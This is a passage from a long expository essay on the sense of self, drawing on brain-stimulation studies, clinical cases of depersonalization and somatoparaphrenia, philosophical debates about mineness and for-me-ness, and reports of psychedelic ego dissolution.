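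The result on the left makes it less likely that the dissociation, the medical term for this kind of detachment, arose only because the tissue was diseased. It doesn't rule this out, because the two sites were strongly connected. A pulse on one side produced a response on the other in about 45 milliseconds, so current on the left may also have disturbed the right.

### The anterior precuneus

Because a single patient could be misleading, and earlier attempts to stimulate the posteromedial cortex had mostly produced no change in experience, Dian Lyu, Parvizi and their colleagues studied nine people with electrodes on both sides of this region. They published the results in *Causal evidence for the processing of bodily self in the anterior precuneus* (2023). One of the nine was the man with the pen, according to Scientific American's *How the Brain Creates Your Physical Sense of Self*, and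 the other eight had seizures that began outside the posteromedial cortex.

Stimulating specific sites in the anterior precuneus changed how all nine patients felt physically and where they seemed to be. The eight new patients described floating, dizziness, a lack of focus and detachment from themselves, and some said it reminded them of psychedelic drugs. In the accompanying data record, Lyu and Parvizi (2023) report that the changes involved the head, trunk and legs, and that stimulating other posteromedial sites did not produce them. According to *Have Scientists Found the Source of Out-of-Body Experiences?* in Air & Space Magazine, none of the eight had a true out-of-body experience.

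The neuroscientist Christophe Lopez, who was not part of the team, suggested on Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2023) that the anterior precuneus is a hub for signals from the inner ear. If so, applying current there would disturb the brain's estimate of how the body is moving, which could explain the sensations of floating and falling. Blanke supposes that disturbed balance signals have a similar effect in out-of-body experiences.

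The effective sites lay outside the default mode network, which many researchers had regarded as the centre of the sense of self, but they were connected with it in both directions. Lyu told Scientific American that the brain may have two systems, one for a narrative self based on memory and one for the bodily self. The earlier patient's results fit this idea fairly well. His two critical sites partly overlapped the default mode network but extended just beyond its border. Neither site responded when he judged statements about his own life, such as whether he had drunk coffee that day, whereas some other posteromedial sites did.

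Parvizi went further on Hawaiʻi Public Radio, suggesting that the brain may use the region to mark whatever a person experiences as belonging to her. The reports don't establish anything so general. A patient who says she is floating has an altered sense of where her body is or how it is moving, but she still takes the floating to be happening to her. Her report would support Parvizi's suggestion only if she described an experience of floating that did not seem to be hers.

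The words "I" and "me" can be confusing here because sources use them differently. Scientific American uses William James's "I" for the feeling of occupying a body, and "me" for the story people tell about themselves. In Limanowski's terms, felt position belongs to the "me", so the current changed the "me". Ehrsson, who ran one of the 2007 full-body experiments, called the findings original but pointed out that they rely on patients' reports and that behavioural tests would be a useful addition.

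### Why one site responds and its neighbour does not

The 2026 preprint by Lyu and colleagues covers far more of the brain's inner surface, with 660 stimulation sites in the cingulate cortex and precuneus of 63 people. Some of the data come from the group's earlier studies, so the preprint is not an independent check on them. At 15.61 per cent of sites, current caused a sensorimotor change, usually in a specific part of the body. At 84 sites (12.73 per cent), it caused what the team calls a complex bodily experience, one that did not reduce to a single sensation. At a few other sites, it made patients dizzy, gave them a sense of spinning, blurred their vision or had effects that were hard to classify. At nearly two thirds of sites, patients noticed no effect.

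The complex experiences varied. Some were the floating and detachment from the anterior precuneus. But when the team stimulated the cingulate cortex further forward, some patients felt foreboding, with changes in heart rate and sensations in the chest, and at the same time felt able to face whatever was coming. A person in that state may still have an entirely ordinary sense of who and where she is, so 12.73 per cent is an upper limit on how often these complex experiences included a disturbed sense of self.

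Only about 10 per cent of sites in the default mode network responded, compared with 58 or 68 per cent, depending on the brain map used, in the action mode network, which helps to prepare and coordinate action. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the default mode network's low rate doesn't rule out a role in the self, because the network integrates information in a way that a local burst of current can't easily turn into a distinct feeling. The test may also be a poor one for the narrative self, since a change in a person's sense of her history and character would be hard to detect in two seconds unless someone asked her about it during the burst.

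Sites that responded were often a few millimetres from sites that did not. To find out why, the team sent single pulses into sites in 28 of the patients and recorded the electrical response at all the other electrodes. A response at another site meant that signals could travel there from the stimulated site. The team then swapped the stimulating and recording sites to measure the connection in the other direction. Sensorimotor sites had stronger outgoing than incoming connections, while complex sites had stronger incoming connections. This is what we would expect if the more elaborate experiences depend on areas that combine signals from many sources.

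The clearest difference involved the insula, a part of the cortex folded deep in the side of the brain. The posterior (rear) insula is important for representing the state of the body, while the anterior (front) insula has more to do with emotion and what stands out as important. Lyu and colleagues paired each responsive site with a silent one no more than 5 millimetres away in the same person. The responsive sites had stronger connections with the posterior insula. Connections with the anterior insula or the lateral frontal cortex did not distinguish the two groups.

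Lyu and colleagues conclude that activating a patch of cortex changes how the body feels only if the patch has the right connections. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the current changes experience. The team didn't block the connection with the insula to see whether the feelings would stop, and they concentrated on the insula partly because many patients happened to have electrodes there. Their detailed map of the connections also leaves out the sites where stimulation produced complex experiences, because those experiences were too varied to compare. The finding therefore explains why current produces a simple sensation at one spot and nothing at the next better than it explains why people feel detached from themselves.

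### A slow rhythm

Implanted electrodes can also record what the brain does when dissociation comes on by itself. Vesuna and colleagues first gave mice ketamine, an anaesthetic that makes people feel detached at lower doses. A rhythm of 1 to 3 cycles a second appeared in the retrosplenial cortex and in no other cortical region they imaged. On a hot plate, the mice still flicked their paws away but stopped licking them. Vesuna and colleagues took this to mean that the mice detected the heat without the usual emotional response.

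They then tested whether the rhythm was responsible. When they used light to drive the same cells in a slow rhythm, without ketamine, the mice again licked their paws less but were no less sociable. When they disabled an ion channel that helps these cells fire rhythmically, ketamine no longer stopped the licking.

In the man with the pen, they found a similar rhythm of about 3.4 cycles a second deep in the posteromedial cortex during the dissociative feelings that preceded his seizures. Stimulating the sites that showed the rhythm brought on such a feeling 11 times out of 13. Stimulating other sites did so once in 105 attempts. Sham stimulation did so once in 26 attempts, right after real stimulation that had caused a strong effect.

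Grent-'t-Jong, Melloni and Uhlhaas (2021), in *Dissociation and Brain Rhythms*, suggest instead that the rhythm marks a reduced level of consciousness, and that dissociation only precedes or accompanies it. The rhythm appeared in mice only at doses of at least 25 milligrams of ketamine per kilogram of body weight, which they equate to 2 or 3 milligrams per kilogram in humans. Researchers who want to induce dissociation in people usually give less than 1 milligram per kilogram, partly to avoid loss of consciousness. Rhythms of 3 to 4 cycles a second also occur in absence seizures, in which a person fully or partly loses consciousness for up to ten seconds. In addition, the man's doctors had stimulated him at 50 pulses a second rather than three.

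The objection is strongest against the experiments on mice. At these doses, the mice still walked about and turned themselves over when placed on their backs, which they stopped being able to do only at a much higher dose. This shows that they were awake, but they may still have been less conscious than usual, and a mouse can't report whether it feels detached from itself. The man could report this, and he held a conversation that he later remembered in detail, so he can't have lost much consciousness, whatever state the same rhythm accompanies in other people.

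It is unclear whether the rhythm causes dissociation in humans. In 2020 Vesuna and colleagues thought that stimulation at 50 pulses a second caused dissociation only in epileptic tissue, which might be able to produce the rhythm. In 2023, eight people felt detached when doctors stimulated their anterior precuneus, although their seizures began elsewhere. Unless the stimulation set off a similar rhythm in them too, dissociation doesn't require the rhythm.

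### Detached from the body without leaving it

The man with the pen felt detached and also became disoriented, so his case can't show whether one can occur without the other. Heydrich, Marillier and colleagues (2019), in *Depersonalization‐ and derealization‐like phenomena of epileptic origin*, searched the records of 450 people with epilepsy in Geneva and found nine whose seizures involved depersonalization, a feeling of detachment from one's own body, thoughts or feelings. All nine identified less with their bodies than usual, to varying degrees, but none reported a change in where they felt they were located or in their first-person perspective.

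One of them felt detached from the body "without leaving the body". Another thought his body was useless and disconnected from his head, and felt like a robot with no control over his actions. A third felt that someone else had entered and taken control of the body. People with depersonalization disorder, a psychiatric condition, give similar reports. When they say they seem to be watching themselves from outside, they usually mean it is *as if* they were watching from there, whereas people in out-of-body experiences really seem to see from outside their bodies.

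The seizures also began in different places. Seven of the nine patients had a seizure focus in the frontal lobe, and in five the affected area included the right premotor cortex, which combines signals from sight, touch and movement. Out-of-body experiences usually involve the temporo-parietal junction. This difference agrees with the scanner studies of illusions, in which the feeling of owning a body and the feeling of being in a particular place relied on partly different brain regions.

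The separation may not be as clean as it looks. Heydrich and colleagues worked from old clinical notes without a standard questionnaire, so some patients may have felt displaced without mentioning it. They also left out anyone who had depersonalization together with derealization, the feeling that the surroundings are unreal. One of the nine patients felt their right arm rise while the right side of their trunk sank, so the felt position of body parts changed, if not that of the whole person. Still, the reports are good evidence that people can feel estranged from their bodies while feeling located in them.

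### A man without most of his insula

Brain damage lasts for years, rather than seconds like a seizure or a burst of current, so it can show whether a person can do without a region altogether. Some neuroscientists had concluded, largely from scans, that the insula is the basis of all human self-awareness, and others thought the anterior cingulate and medial prefrontal cortex played important roles. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012), in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage*, tested these ideas on a 57-year-old man they call R. In 1980, a viral infection of the brain destroyed about 90 per cent of his insula and 99 per cent of his anterior cingulate, along with much of his medial prefrontal cortex and the structures he needed to form new memories.

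While R was doing another task, an experimenter pretended to wipe R's nose and left black make-up on it. Fifteen minutes later R looked in a mirror, wiped the make-up off and remarked, "I wonder how that got there?" On two separate days he looked for himself in 32 photographs, half of which included him, and made no mistakes, even though some showed him at ages he could not remember. When the researchers cropped the photographs to show only faces, he recognised himself in just 8 of 16, but he never mistook anyone else for himself. Like most people, he felt more ticklish when the experimenter tickled him than when he tickled himself, which suggests that his brain still distinguished his own actions from other people's. He also had a stable view of his own personality, despite severe amnesia.

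So the destroyed regions are not necessary for most of what Philippi and colleagues call self-awareness, at least in someone who has had three decades to adapt. Their tests mainly covered recognition, agency and self-knowledge. They provide less evidence about whether R, unlike the Geneva patients, felt that his body was his own, though nothing in his behaviour suggests he didn't. In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015) found that pain can also keep its emotional side after such damage.

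R had lost the whole right posterior insula and all but about an eighth of the left. This may be compatible with the importance that Lyu and colleagues give to connections with that region, because they studied what makes a sudden disturbance noticeable in a brain with an intact insula. A person might need the posterior insula to notice such a disturbance without needing it to have a bodily self at all.

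Philippi and colleagues think that self-awareness arises from interactions across a wider network, including the brainstem, the thalamus and the posteromedial cortex, all of which were largely intact in R. His case is compatible with this idea but can't test it, because a test would require a person without a posteromedial cortex.

### When the patient stops responding

The closest example of such a person is a 45-year-old man whose surgeons removed a tumour from his left posteromedial cortex while he was awake. *Disrupting posterior cingulate connectivity disconnects consciousness from the external environment* (Herbet, Lafargue and colleagues, 2014) reports that when the nerve fibres beneath his left posterior cingulate were stimulated, he stopped the naming task, stared, and did not respond to instructions for about four seconds. This happened all three times the spot was stimulated, while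 six control stimulations nearby had no effect. Each time, he said afterwards that he had been as if in a dream. He described a sun the first time, being on a beach the second, and being surrounded by a white landscape the third.

The current cut off his awareness of the operating room. Whether it also interrupted his experience depends on whether his dream reports are accurate, and Herbet and colleagues warn that he may have unintentionally made the dreams up after he came round. Such dreams would not be unusual. *Foundations of Human Consciousness* describes experiments in which volunteers who had become unresponsive under an anaesthetic or in sleep were woken and interviewed at once, and most reported having had experiences. If the patient's reports are accurate, he still experienced himself as being somewhere even though he was unaware of the room, whereas the man with the pen remained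 aware of the room but became disoriented in it.

The surgeons then removed part of the left precuneus, posterior cingulate and retrosplenial cortex. For about a month afterwards, the patient had no negative thoughts and did not brood. He described absolute happiness and a sense of timelessness. His right hand felt "transparent", and he could not tell where it was without looking. He was fully conscious during these changes in how he felt about his life and how he experienced his body. As Discover objected, it is hard to see how the removed tissue could be essential to consciousness if he remained conscious without it. The brief current may have disrupted a much larger network than the surgery did.

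Other cases of damage had different effects. *A novel cognitive neurosurgery approach for supramaximal resection of non-dominant precuneal gliomas* describes removing a tumour from the right precuneus and the adjoining cingulate region without causing cognitive impairment. But Atlas of Science's *Consciousness hidden in the brain fissure* describes a 60-year-old woman whose awareness was impaired after a head injury left a lesion under the left posteromedial cortex. A blow to the head can damage many places at once, so her case is harder to interpret than a planned operation. In all three patients, the damage was on one side only.

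Seizures that begin in the posteromedial cortex vary just as much. Parvizi and colleagues cite earlier patients who stared and stopped responding, one who had a feeling of falling, and one with depersonalization. Their own patient had seizures that disturbed his sense of self, but when his doctors reduced his medication in hospital, he also had one that spread until his whole body stiffened and jerked, and he lost awareness. A likely reason is that a seizure that stays small disturbs the sense of self, while one that spreads, perhaps through the region's wide connections with the thalamus, disrupts consciousness in general.

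None of these patients provides a clear case of experience with no sense of self. Those who lost awareness had nothing to report from that time, so we can't tell whether they had an experience without a sense of self or no experience at all. Those who stayed awake described themselves as floating, detached or listening. Their use of the word "I" proves little, because it is hard to describe a past episode without it. The behavior of the man with the pen is better evidence of a sense of self. During his seizures, he was afraid because he did not know where he was, and he reached for a wall to steady himself.

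## Do people who disown their thoughts, feelings or bodies still have experiences of their own?

The man with the pen disowned some of his thoughts, but usually for less than half a minute. Other people disown their thoughts, feelings or limbs for weeks or years, and can discuss it with a doctor while it lasts. Several philosophers have used such cases to argue that an experience need not feel like one's own. The cases come from four conditions, which differ in how much they disturb what patients experience and what they believe.

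### Four ways of disowning

People with depersonalization disorder live for long periods with the kind of detachment that the Geneva patients felt during seizures. Letheby (2020), in *Being for no-one*, quotes a patient who can look at a hand or foot and not feel that it is their own. When writing, the patient sees the hand move but doesn't seem to be telling it to. "It almost feels like I have died," the patient adds. Billon and Kriegel, in *Jaspers’ Dilemma*, cite someone who feels so detached from an aching body part that the ache seems like "somebody else's pain". These patients know that the hand or the pain is theirs, so the disturbance is in their experience rather than their beliefs. It can affect bodily ownership, bodily agency and mental ownership, though not every patient loses all three.

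Thought insertion is a symptom of schizophrenia in which a person believes that some of the thoughts in her mind are someone else's. These thoughts can be mundane. *Thought Insertion as a Self-Disturbance* describes a man who would suddenly have the thought of buying bananas when he had not been thinking about the supermarket. It seemed to him that someone else was in the supermarket, thinking it. He was troubled by the constant interruptions rather than by the thought itself. Patients usually insist that they mean such claims literally, so their beliefs are disturbed, and their experience seems to differ too. Guillot quotes a woman who said that her own thoughts might have the same content as the inserted ones, but "the feeling isn't the same". Philosophers disagree about whether such patients lack the sense of mental ownership or only the sense of mental agency.

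In somatoparaphrenia, which typically follows a stroke in the right half of the brain, a patient denies that her left arm or leg is hers and often says it belongs to someone else. Most patients can't feel anything in the disowned limb, and many also fail to notice things on their left. This denial is usually a delusion, but the missing sensation suggests that experience has changed as well.

A person with Cotard's syndrome believes that she is dead, that she doesn't exist, or that she has lost her blood or organs. The philosopher Gennaro quotes a man who said, "I speak, breathe and eat, but I am dead." He also describes a woman who was convinced that her brain had vanished and her body was translucent, and who constantly felt she had no identity. The man could still think about himself, though what he thought was false, so he had not lost cognitive self-consciousness. The woman may have lost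 something more basic. Billon regards Cotard's syndrome as the delusional counterpart of depersonalization: patients have a similar experience but believe it. On that view, both experience and belief are disturbed. The evidence is hard to interpret, however, because most patients are also severely depressed and anxious, and no symptom appeared in all the patients Jules Cotard described.

### The niece's hand

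*Feeling touches in someone else's hand* (Bottini, Bisiach and colleagues, 2002) describes the best-known case in this debate, a woman with somatoparaphrenia called FB. After a stroke, she believed that her left hand belonged to her niece. She knew who and where she was, and showed no other sign of mental decline. When experimenters touched the hand after asking her to report touches on her own left hand, she felt nothing. She did feel the touches when they asked her to report touches on her niece's hand instead. Bottini and colleagues suggest that calling it her niece's hand briefly removed a conflict between what she believed about the hand and what she could feel in it.

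They then asked how she could feel touches on someone else's hand. FB agreed that it was strange. She said her absent-minded niece kept leaving the hand behind on her bed, so she looked after it until the niece came back.

In *Mental ownership and higher-order thought*, Lane and Liang (2010) use FB's case to argue against David Rosenthal's theory of consciousness. According to Rosenthal, a mental state is conscious when the person has a further thought, usually an unconscious one, that she is in that state. On his view, this higher-order thought always represents her as the state's owner, so she can't be conscious of a pain as another person's. She can be wrong about almost anything else concerning herself, and might even believe that she is Barack Obama. Lane and Liang argue that FB was conscious of a touch without representing it as hers. If so, a person can be conscious of a sensation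 without experiencing it as her own.

Rosenthal replied that FB was wrong only about where the sensation was. An amputee may feel pain in a missing foot without doubting that the pain is his, and FB might similarly have felt her own sensation in what she took to be her niece's hand. Lane and Liang object that the apparent place of a sensation is part of what a person feels, and doesn't settle who she takes to be feeling it. They also point out that Rosenthal allows a higher-order thought to misdescribe a mental state, or even to describe one that doesn't exist, and they think he has no good reason to deny that it could also get the owner wrong.

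That is a fair criticism of the theory, but it shows only that such a mistake is possible. FB's answer suggests that she did not make it. She explained how her niece's hand came to be on her bed, and never suggested that her niece felt the touches. Billon and Kriegel know of four patients who can feel touch in a limb they disown, and none of them claims to feel a *sensation* that belongs to someone else. Lane and Liang say that someone should have asked FB, "Are you sure it is you who is feeling your niece's sensation?", but nobody did. As it stands, the case shows that a person can lose ownership of a hand and still feel touch in it, but not that she can disown the touch.

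Moro, Zampini and Aglioti, in *Changes in spatial position of hands modify tactile extinction but not disownership*, provide further evidence that feeling touch on a limb is separate from feeling that the limb is one's own. In two patients with damage to the right side of the brain, moving the hands to a new position changed how well the patients noticed touches on the disowned hand, but they still disowned it.

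Lane (2012) has a better case for his purpose in *Toward an explanatory framework for mental ownership*. DP, a 23-year-old man, fell ill on a long flight, with a racing heart and a fear of suffocating, and complained of "double visions" from then on. He saw each object normally, not doubled, but needed a second step to recognise that he was the one seeing it. He had no such trouble when he began an action himself. Doctors who followed him for a year found no neurological damage and no psychiatric diagnosis that fitted, and neither antidepressants nor antipsychotics helped.

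DP had trouble with the ownership of an experience, his seeing, rather than of a limb. During the first step he seems to have had a visual experience without mineness. Even if the experience was his from the start and he only recognized this late, something about how seeing felt to him had probably changed, because healthy people don't notice any second step when they look at a cup.

### Jaspers' dilemma

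In 1913, the psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers held that every perception, thought and feeling has a quality of "being mine". Yet some of his patients described thoughts that came to them from elsewhere, and one said that his vocal cords had shouted but he had not. Jaspers recognised that these reports conflicted with his view. He could believe the patients and give up his view, or keep it and treat their reports as impossible to understand. He leaned towards the first option in some passages and firmly chose the second in others.

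Billon and Kriegel restate the dilemma for present-day theories, including Rosenthal's, that tie consciousness to what they call subjectivity. According to their subjectivity principle, a mental state can be phenomenally conscious only if it has subjectivity, meaning that its subject experiences it as hers. They use "mineness" and "for-me-ness" interchangeably for this, but in Guillot's terms it is mineness. The argument against the principle has three premises:

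1. Some patients report that certain of their mental states don't feel like theirs.
2. We can make sense of these reports only if the states are conscious and lack subjectivity.
3. We should make sense of these reports.

If all three premises are true, some conscious states lack subjectivity and the principle is false. Billon and Kriegel want to keep the principle, so they have to reject a premise.

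They think the first premise may well fail for somatoparaphrenia, for the reason discussed in the case of FB, but not for the other cases. It is hard to defend rejecting the third premise on the grounds that the reports make no sense, as Jaspers claimed. Sixty years of research have produced no convincing evidence that people with delusions reason abnormally in deductive tasks. People with depersonalization disorder aren't deluded. They have normal general intelligence and differ from healthy people only in a few specific aspects of perceptual memory and attention.

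People who reject the second premise usually say that inserted thoughts lack only a sense of agency. On this view, the man with the bananas experiences the thought as his, in that it occurs in his mind, but not as something he is doing. Billon and Kriegel point out that many ordinary thoughts also arise without our choosing them. A loving mother with obsessive thoughts may be horrified by the thought that she should kill her child. She didn't choose the thought and she rejects it completely, but it still feels like hers. People with schizophrenia who also have intrusive thoughts of this kind can tell them apart from inserted ones. So neither a lack of agency nor a lack of agreement with the thought can fully explain the difference.

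### Something extra, or nothing felt at all?

Billon and Kriegel's first alternative is that inserted thoughts have a positive feeling of foreignness that other thoughts lack. This feeling could be an unusual mixture of familiar ones. The proposal fits the way patients complain of an intrusion, but one of Billon and Kriegel's objections to the agency reply also applies to it. Both views require correcting patients, who deny that the thought feels like theirs. If an inserted thought has everything an ordinary thought has, plus a feeling of foreignness, then it does feel like the patient's own. The woman whom Guillot quotes describes both a missing feeling of ownership and an added feeling of foreignness. She said that the thought sometimes seemed to be hers, "but I don't get the feeling that it is", and that "the feeling is that it is somebody else's".

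As Billon and Kriegel acknowledge, people with depersonalization disorder mostly complain that something is missing. They suggest a bolder reply for these patients, which Billon had already proposed for thought insertion. Perhaps the disowned state does lack subjectivity but isn't phenomenally conscious either, and the patient instead experiences a second state, her awareness of the first. Billon and Kriegel imagine a device in a person's brain that detects her unconscious attitudes and voices them in her head. When she meets a man she has reason to detest, she hears "I hate him!" She experiences the voice but not the hatred, and the voice seems foreign even if she knows that the hatred is hers.

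Some patients talk as if they had no experience. One told her doctor that kissing her husband was like kissing a table, and another felt "like a zombie". Letheby doubts that such remarks are clear enough to support the claim that these patients have no experience. A philosopher's zombie has no experience at all, but someone who says she feels like a zombie probably means that she feels numb. Other reports fit the claim badly. A patient of the psychologist Pierre Janet said, "It was painful and my arm felt like withdrawing," but also that the pain did not reach the soul. The patient was unsure whether to call this suffering, but it is hard to believe that the pain felt like nothing.

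The reply also has a drawback, as its proponents admit, because it requires that someone can be aware of a mental state in a seemingly immediate way when there is nothing it is like to be in that state. It also makes the subjectivity principle hard to test, because whenever a patient reports a conscious state that doesn't feel like hers, a defender of the principle can declare the state unconscious. The simpler reading is that people with depersonalization disorder have real pains, thoughts and feelings that are oddly distant and lack mineness.

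### Can for-me-ness be disturbed but not lost?

Someone who accepts this can still hold that every experience has for-me-ness in the narrower sense. Henriksen, Parnas and Zahavi (2019) do so in *Thought insertion and disturbed for-me-ness (minimal selfhood) in schizophrenia*. They argue that the patient still experiences an inserted thought from a first-person perspective, so the thought keeps its for-me-ness. In their view, for-me-ness can be disturbed but can never be absent from an experience, and they relate thought insertion to such a disturbance.

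The man with the bananas illustrates the first part of their view. He said that he had the thought in his head, and he was aware of it directly, without overhearing it or inferring it from his behaviour as a psychiatrist would have to. This direct awareness is enough for for-me-ness on Guillot's definition, so she discusses thought insertion as a possible case of for-me-ness and me-ness without mineness. Kean, whom Fingelkurts and Fingelkurts quote, makes a similar distinction in describing her own illness. She writes that none of her thoughts, emotions or actions belong to her any more, but she also describes "a painful void of existence that only I can feel".

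The second part of the view, about disturbance, is less clear. *The future of phenomenological psychopathology* reports an objection by Feyaerts, Nelson and Sass that the minimal self can't be both a universal feature of consciousness and the thing that is distinctively disturbed in schizophrenia. But a universal feature can still vary in degree, as loudness does among sounds. The difficulty is that we know what it is for a sound to be louder, but it is hard to say what it would be for a thought to be less present to the person thinking it. If for-me-ness is simply the thought's being present to her, it seems to be all or nothing. If it is something richer that can weaken, we need a reason to think that it can't weaken until it disappears. *Thought insertion and the minimal self* (2022) makes the related complaint that writers in this debate use "minimal selfhood" with two different meanings.

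### Explaining the symptoms without for-me-ness

Sá Pereira (2026) argues in *For-me-ness* that clinical cases give us no reason to believe in for-me-ness, a felt quality of being one's own that every experience supposedly has before the person reflects on it. He accepts that people perceive the world from a point of view and normally treat their experiences as their own, but he asks whether this felt quality helps to explain anything.

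Sá Pereira discusses depersonalization disorder in most detail. Besides feeling detached, patients may have blunted emotions, faint mental images, altered memories, a distorted sense of time or a feeling that the world is unreal. Some feel detached from themselves but hardly at all from the world, and others the reverse. People with post-traumatic stress disorder can be emotionally numb without the other symptoms. Sá Pereira argues that if the disorder came from the failure of a single feature of all experience, patients would resemble each other much more than they do. He thinks several partly independent systems fail in different combinations, and that when enough of them fail, a patient says she has lost her self.

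He also proposes that the brain unconsciously registers where things are in relation to the body. An experience feels like one's own only when this information enters a self-model, a lasting representation of oneself that a person uses to remember, deliberate and report. If the information doesn't enter the self-model, she can be conscious of the world without any sense that the experience is hers. On this account, depersonalization is a real loss of mineness, and for-me-ness is not a universal feature of experience.

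The variety of symptoms in depersonalization is good evidence against theories that attribute the whole disorder to a loss of mineness. It is weaker evidence against Zahavi, who denies that for-me-ness is lost in depersonalization and so has no reason to expect uniform symptoms. Sá Pereira replies that if for-me-ness is present whatever the patient reports, it explains nothing, and no evidence could count against the claim that it is present. He regards Zahavi's claim as a way of interpreting cases, not as a hypothesis that they support.

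A defender can reply that for-me-ness isn't meant to compete with brain mechanisms, because it concerns how an experience appears to someone, not what produces it. Sá Pereira considers this reply but rejects its distinction between the two, because he thinks an experience appears to someone just by the brain handling information in the right way. The clinical cases can't establish this general claim about consciousness.

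The patients also pose a problem for his account of ownership. People with depersonalization disorder remember their detached thoughts and pains, report them, worry about them and correctly judge them to be theirs. The information has evidently reached the self-model in most of the ways he lists, yet they still lack the feeling of ownership. He could answer that the emotional connection has failed. He quotes Adam Bradley's suggestion that such a patient may feel joy at seeing someone she loves, but the joy doesn't move her to think or act as it normally would. This is plausible and would explain why the joy seems foreign. This answer would make the sense of ownership depend more on emotion and motivation than on memory and report.

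### Mineness and for-me-ness

The four conditions bear on different forms of universalism. Somatoparaphrenia counts against the claim that people always feel the body parts in which they have sensations to be their own. Thought insertion and depersonalization count against universalism about mineness, as does DP's case. Depersonalization is stronger evidence than thought insertion because the patients are not deluded. Cotard's syndrome might be evidence that people can lose me-ness, the awareness of themselves, but only if patients who say that they don't exist are describing a feeling. If they have instead come to believe it, as people come to believe other false things in severe depression, they may be as aware of themselves as anyone else.

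For-me-ness is harder to lose. Coseru (2024), in *Can There Be Something It Is Like to Be No One*, holds that consciousness is always *for* someone, but that owning an experience depends on more complex abilities, which infants and animals may lack. A person could then stop owning their experiences while those experiences were still for them. In perhaps the most extreme report that Billon and Kriegel cite, there was "literally no more experience of 'me' at all", and the person's body, thoughts and emotions seemed to have no owner and no person behind them. If this is accurate, both me-ness and mineness had gone. But the person was still aware of the thoughts and emotions, which is all that for-me-ness means in Guillot's sense. Sá Pereira doesn't dispute that experience is for someone in this weak sense, but denies that this adds anything to what the experience is like.

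## Do psychedelic drugs produce experience with no self in it?

People with depersonalization disorder may feel that their thoughts and bodies are not their own. Some people who take psychedelic drugs describe losing more than that. They remember a period when they were still conscious but there was no "I", no body and no place. Researchers began calling this ego dissolution in the 1950s, when they were giving volunteers mescaline and LSD. Most people who describe it are healthy and have sobered up by the time they do, so delusion is less of a concern than in the psychiatric cases.

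*Looking for the Self* (Millière, 2017) reviews three classes of drug whose users talk about losing themselves. Classical psychedelics, which include LSD, mescaline, DMT and the psilocybin in magic mushrooms, activate a type of serotonin receptor. Dissociative anaesthetics such as ketamine block the NMDA receptor. Salvinorin A, from the plant *Salvia divinorum*, activates the kappa opioid receptor. Users may mean quite different things by losing themselves. Some feel that they are dying or merging with the room. Others feel cut off from their bodies, or don't recognise themselves in a mirror. Someone who doesn't recognise her reflection may still be thinking about herself.

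Millière also ran a computer analysis of thousands of accounts on Erowid, a website where drug users describe their experiences. About 7 per cent of the accounts involving these drugs described ego dissolution.

### Measuring a loss of ego

Researchers usually measure ego dissolution with a questionnaire. The Ego-Dissolution Inventory, which Nour and colleagues published in 2016, has eight statements, including "I lost all sense of ego" and "I felt at one with the universe". After the drug has worn off, the user rates each statement from 0 (no more than usual) to 100 (entirely or completely).

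Nour's team tested the inventory online with 691 people, who rated their past experiences with psychedelics, cocaine and alcohol. The participants also rated eight statements about ego inflation, or feeling more self-assured than usual. As the team expected, people who agreed with one statement about dissolution tended to agree with the others, the same was true of the inflation statements, and the two sets of answers were largely independent. Dissolution scores were high for psychedelics, especially at larger doses, but not for cocaine or alcohol. The inventory evidently measures a real effect of psychedelics.

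It is less clear what the effect consists of, because none of the eight statements defines "self" or "ego". Jason Day and Dan Zahavi make this criticism in *Psychedelic ego-dissolution* (2026), as Millière did earlier. Suppose one woman on psilocybin stops caring what other people think of her, and another loses all awareness of her body, her whereabouts and her name. Both might give "I lost all sense of ego" a rating of 90. Millière adds that several of the statements are almost identical, so people unsurprisingly answer them in the same way.

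The statement about the universe is also a problem because feeling at one with everything may not be the same as losing oneself. *Development and psychometric evaluation of the Oneness Experience Scale* treats these as separate parts of the experience of oneness. The two are correlated, but the results suggest that a person can experience either without the other. A high score on the Ego-Dissolution Inventory might therefore partly reflect a feeling of unity.

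### A self-model that comes apart

In 2017, Letheby and the philosopher Philip Gerrans proposed an explanation of what the drugs disrupt. When a woman looks at a red mug, her brain processes its colour and shape partly separately, but she sees both as features of one object. Letheby and Gerrans think the brain does something similar with information about the woman herself. Its self-model binds her sensations, thoughts, feelings and actions by representing them as belonging to a single lasting thing. Under a psychedelic, they propose, the model stops being integrated, which they call unbinding. She still has sensations and thoughts, but they no longer seem to belong to anyone.

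Letheby links the self-model to two sets of brain regions, the default mode network and the salience network. The salience network helps pick out what matters to a person at a given moment. Studies without drugs had already connected both networks with the sense of self, and psychedelics disturb both. The account also helps explain why ego dissolution varies so much, because a model that integrates many kinds of information could lose some of them and keep others. This gives us reason to expect partial losses, but it doesn't establish whether the model can lose all of them at once.

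Letheby and Gerrans hold that to be self-conscious is to experience oneself as a single, immaterial substance that owns one's thoughts and initiates one's actions, and that psychedelic users lose this experience. Day and Zahavi object that hardly any theorist of the self defines it this way, except those who want to deny that it exists. The psychologist Ulric Neisser, for example, distinguished five kinds of self-knowledge, none of which requires an immaterial substance. A person could lose the feeling of being such a substance, if she ever had it, and keep other kinds of self-awareness, such as feeling her feet on the floor.

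Letheby and Gerrans also think that ego dissolution contains an element of truth, because what the self-model represents does not exist. But losing a representation of something is not evidence that the thing never existed. A patient under anaesthetic, for example, loses awareness of the operating theatre even though it is still there.

### The case from 5-MeO-DMT

In 2020, Letheby and Millière separately argued that some drug experiences lack self-consciousness altogether. Their best evidence came from 5-MeO-DMT, a psychedelic found in several plants and in the secretions of the Sonoran Desert toad. When a person inhales it, the effects begin within seconds and mostly end within half an hour.

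The writer Michael Pollan took the drug for his book *How to Change Your Mind* (2018). He felt terror, and then "'I' was no more, blasted to a confetti cloud". No point of reference remained, yet the terror continued. He had the thought "Is this what death feels like?", though "there was no longer a thinker to have it". As the drug wore off, space and time came back first, then his familiar "I", and soon afterwards the feeling of his body.

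Billon and Kriegel reply that the disowned states in depersonalization might not be conscious. Letheby wanted a case to which this reply would not apply. Pollan and others describe their experiences on psychedelics as some of the most intense of their lives. One user of 5-MeO-DMT could not see, hear or feel anything and had no thoughts, but was in a state of "infinite bliss". A volunteer given DMT in a study was "devoid of self, of thought, of time, of space", but was aware of a white light and felt ecstasy.

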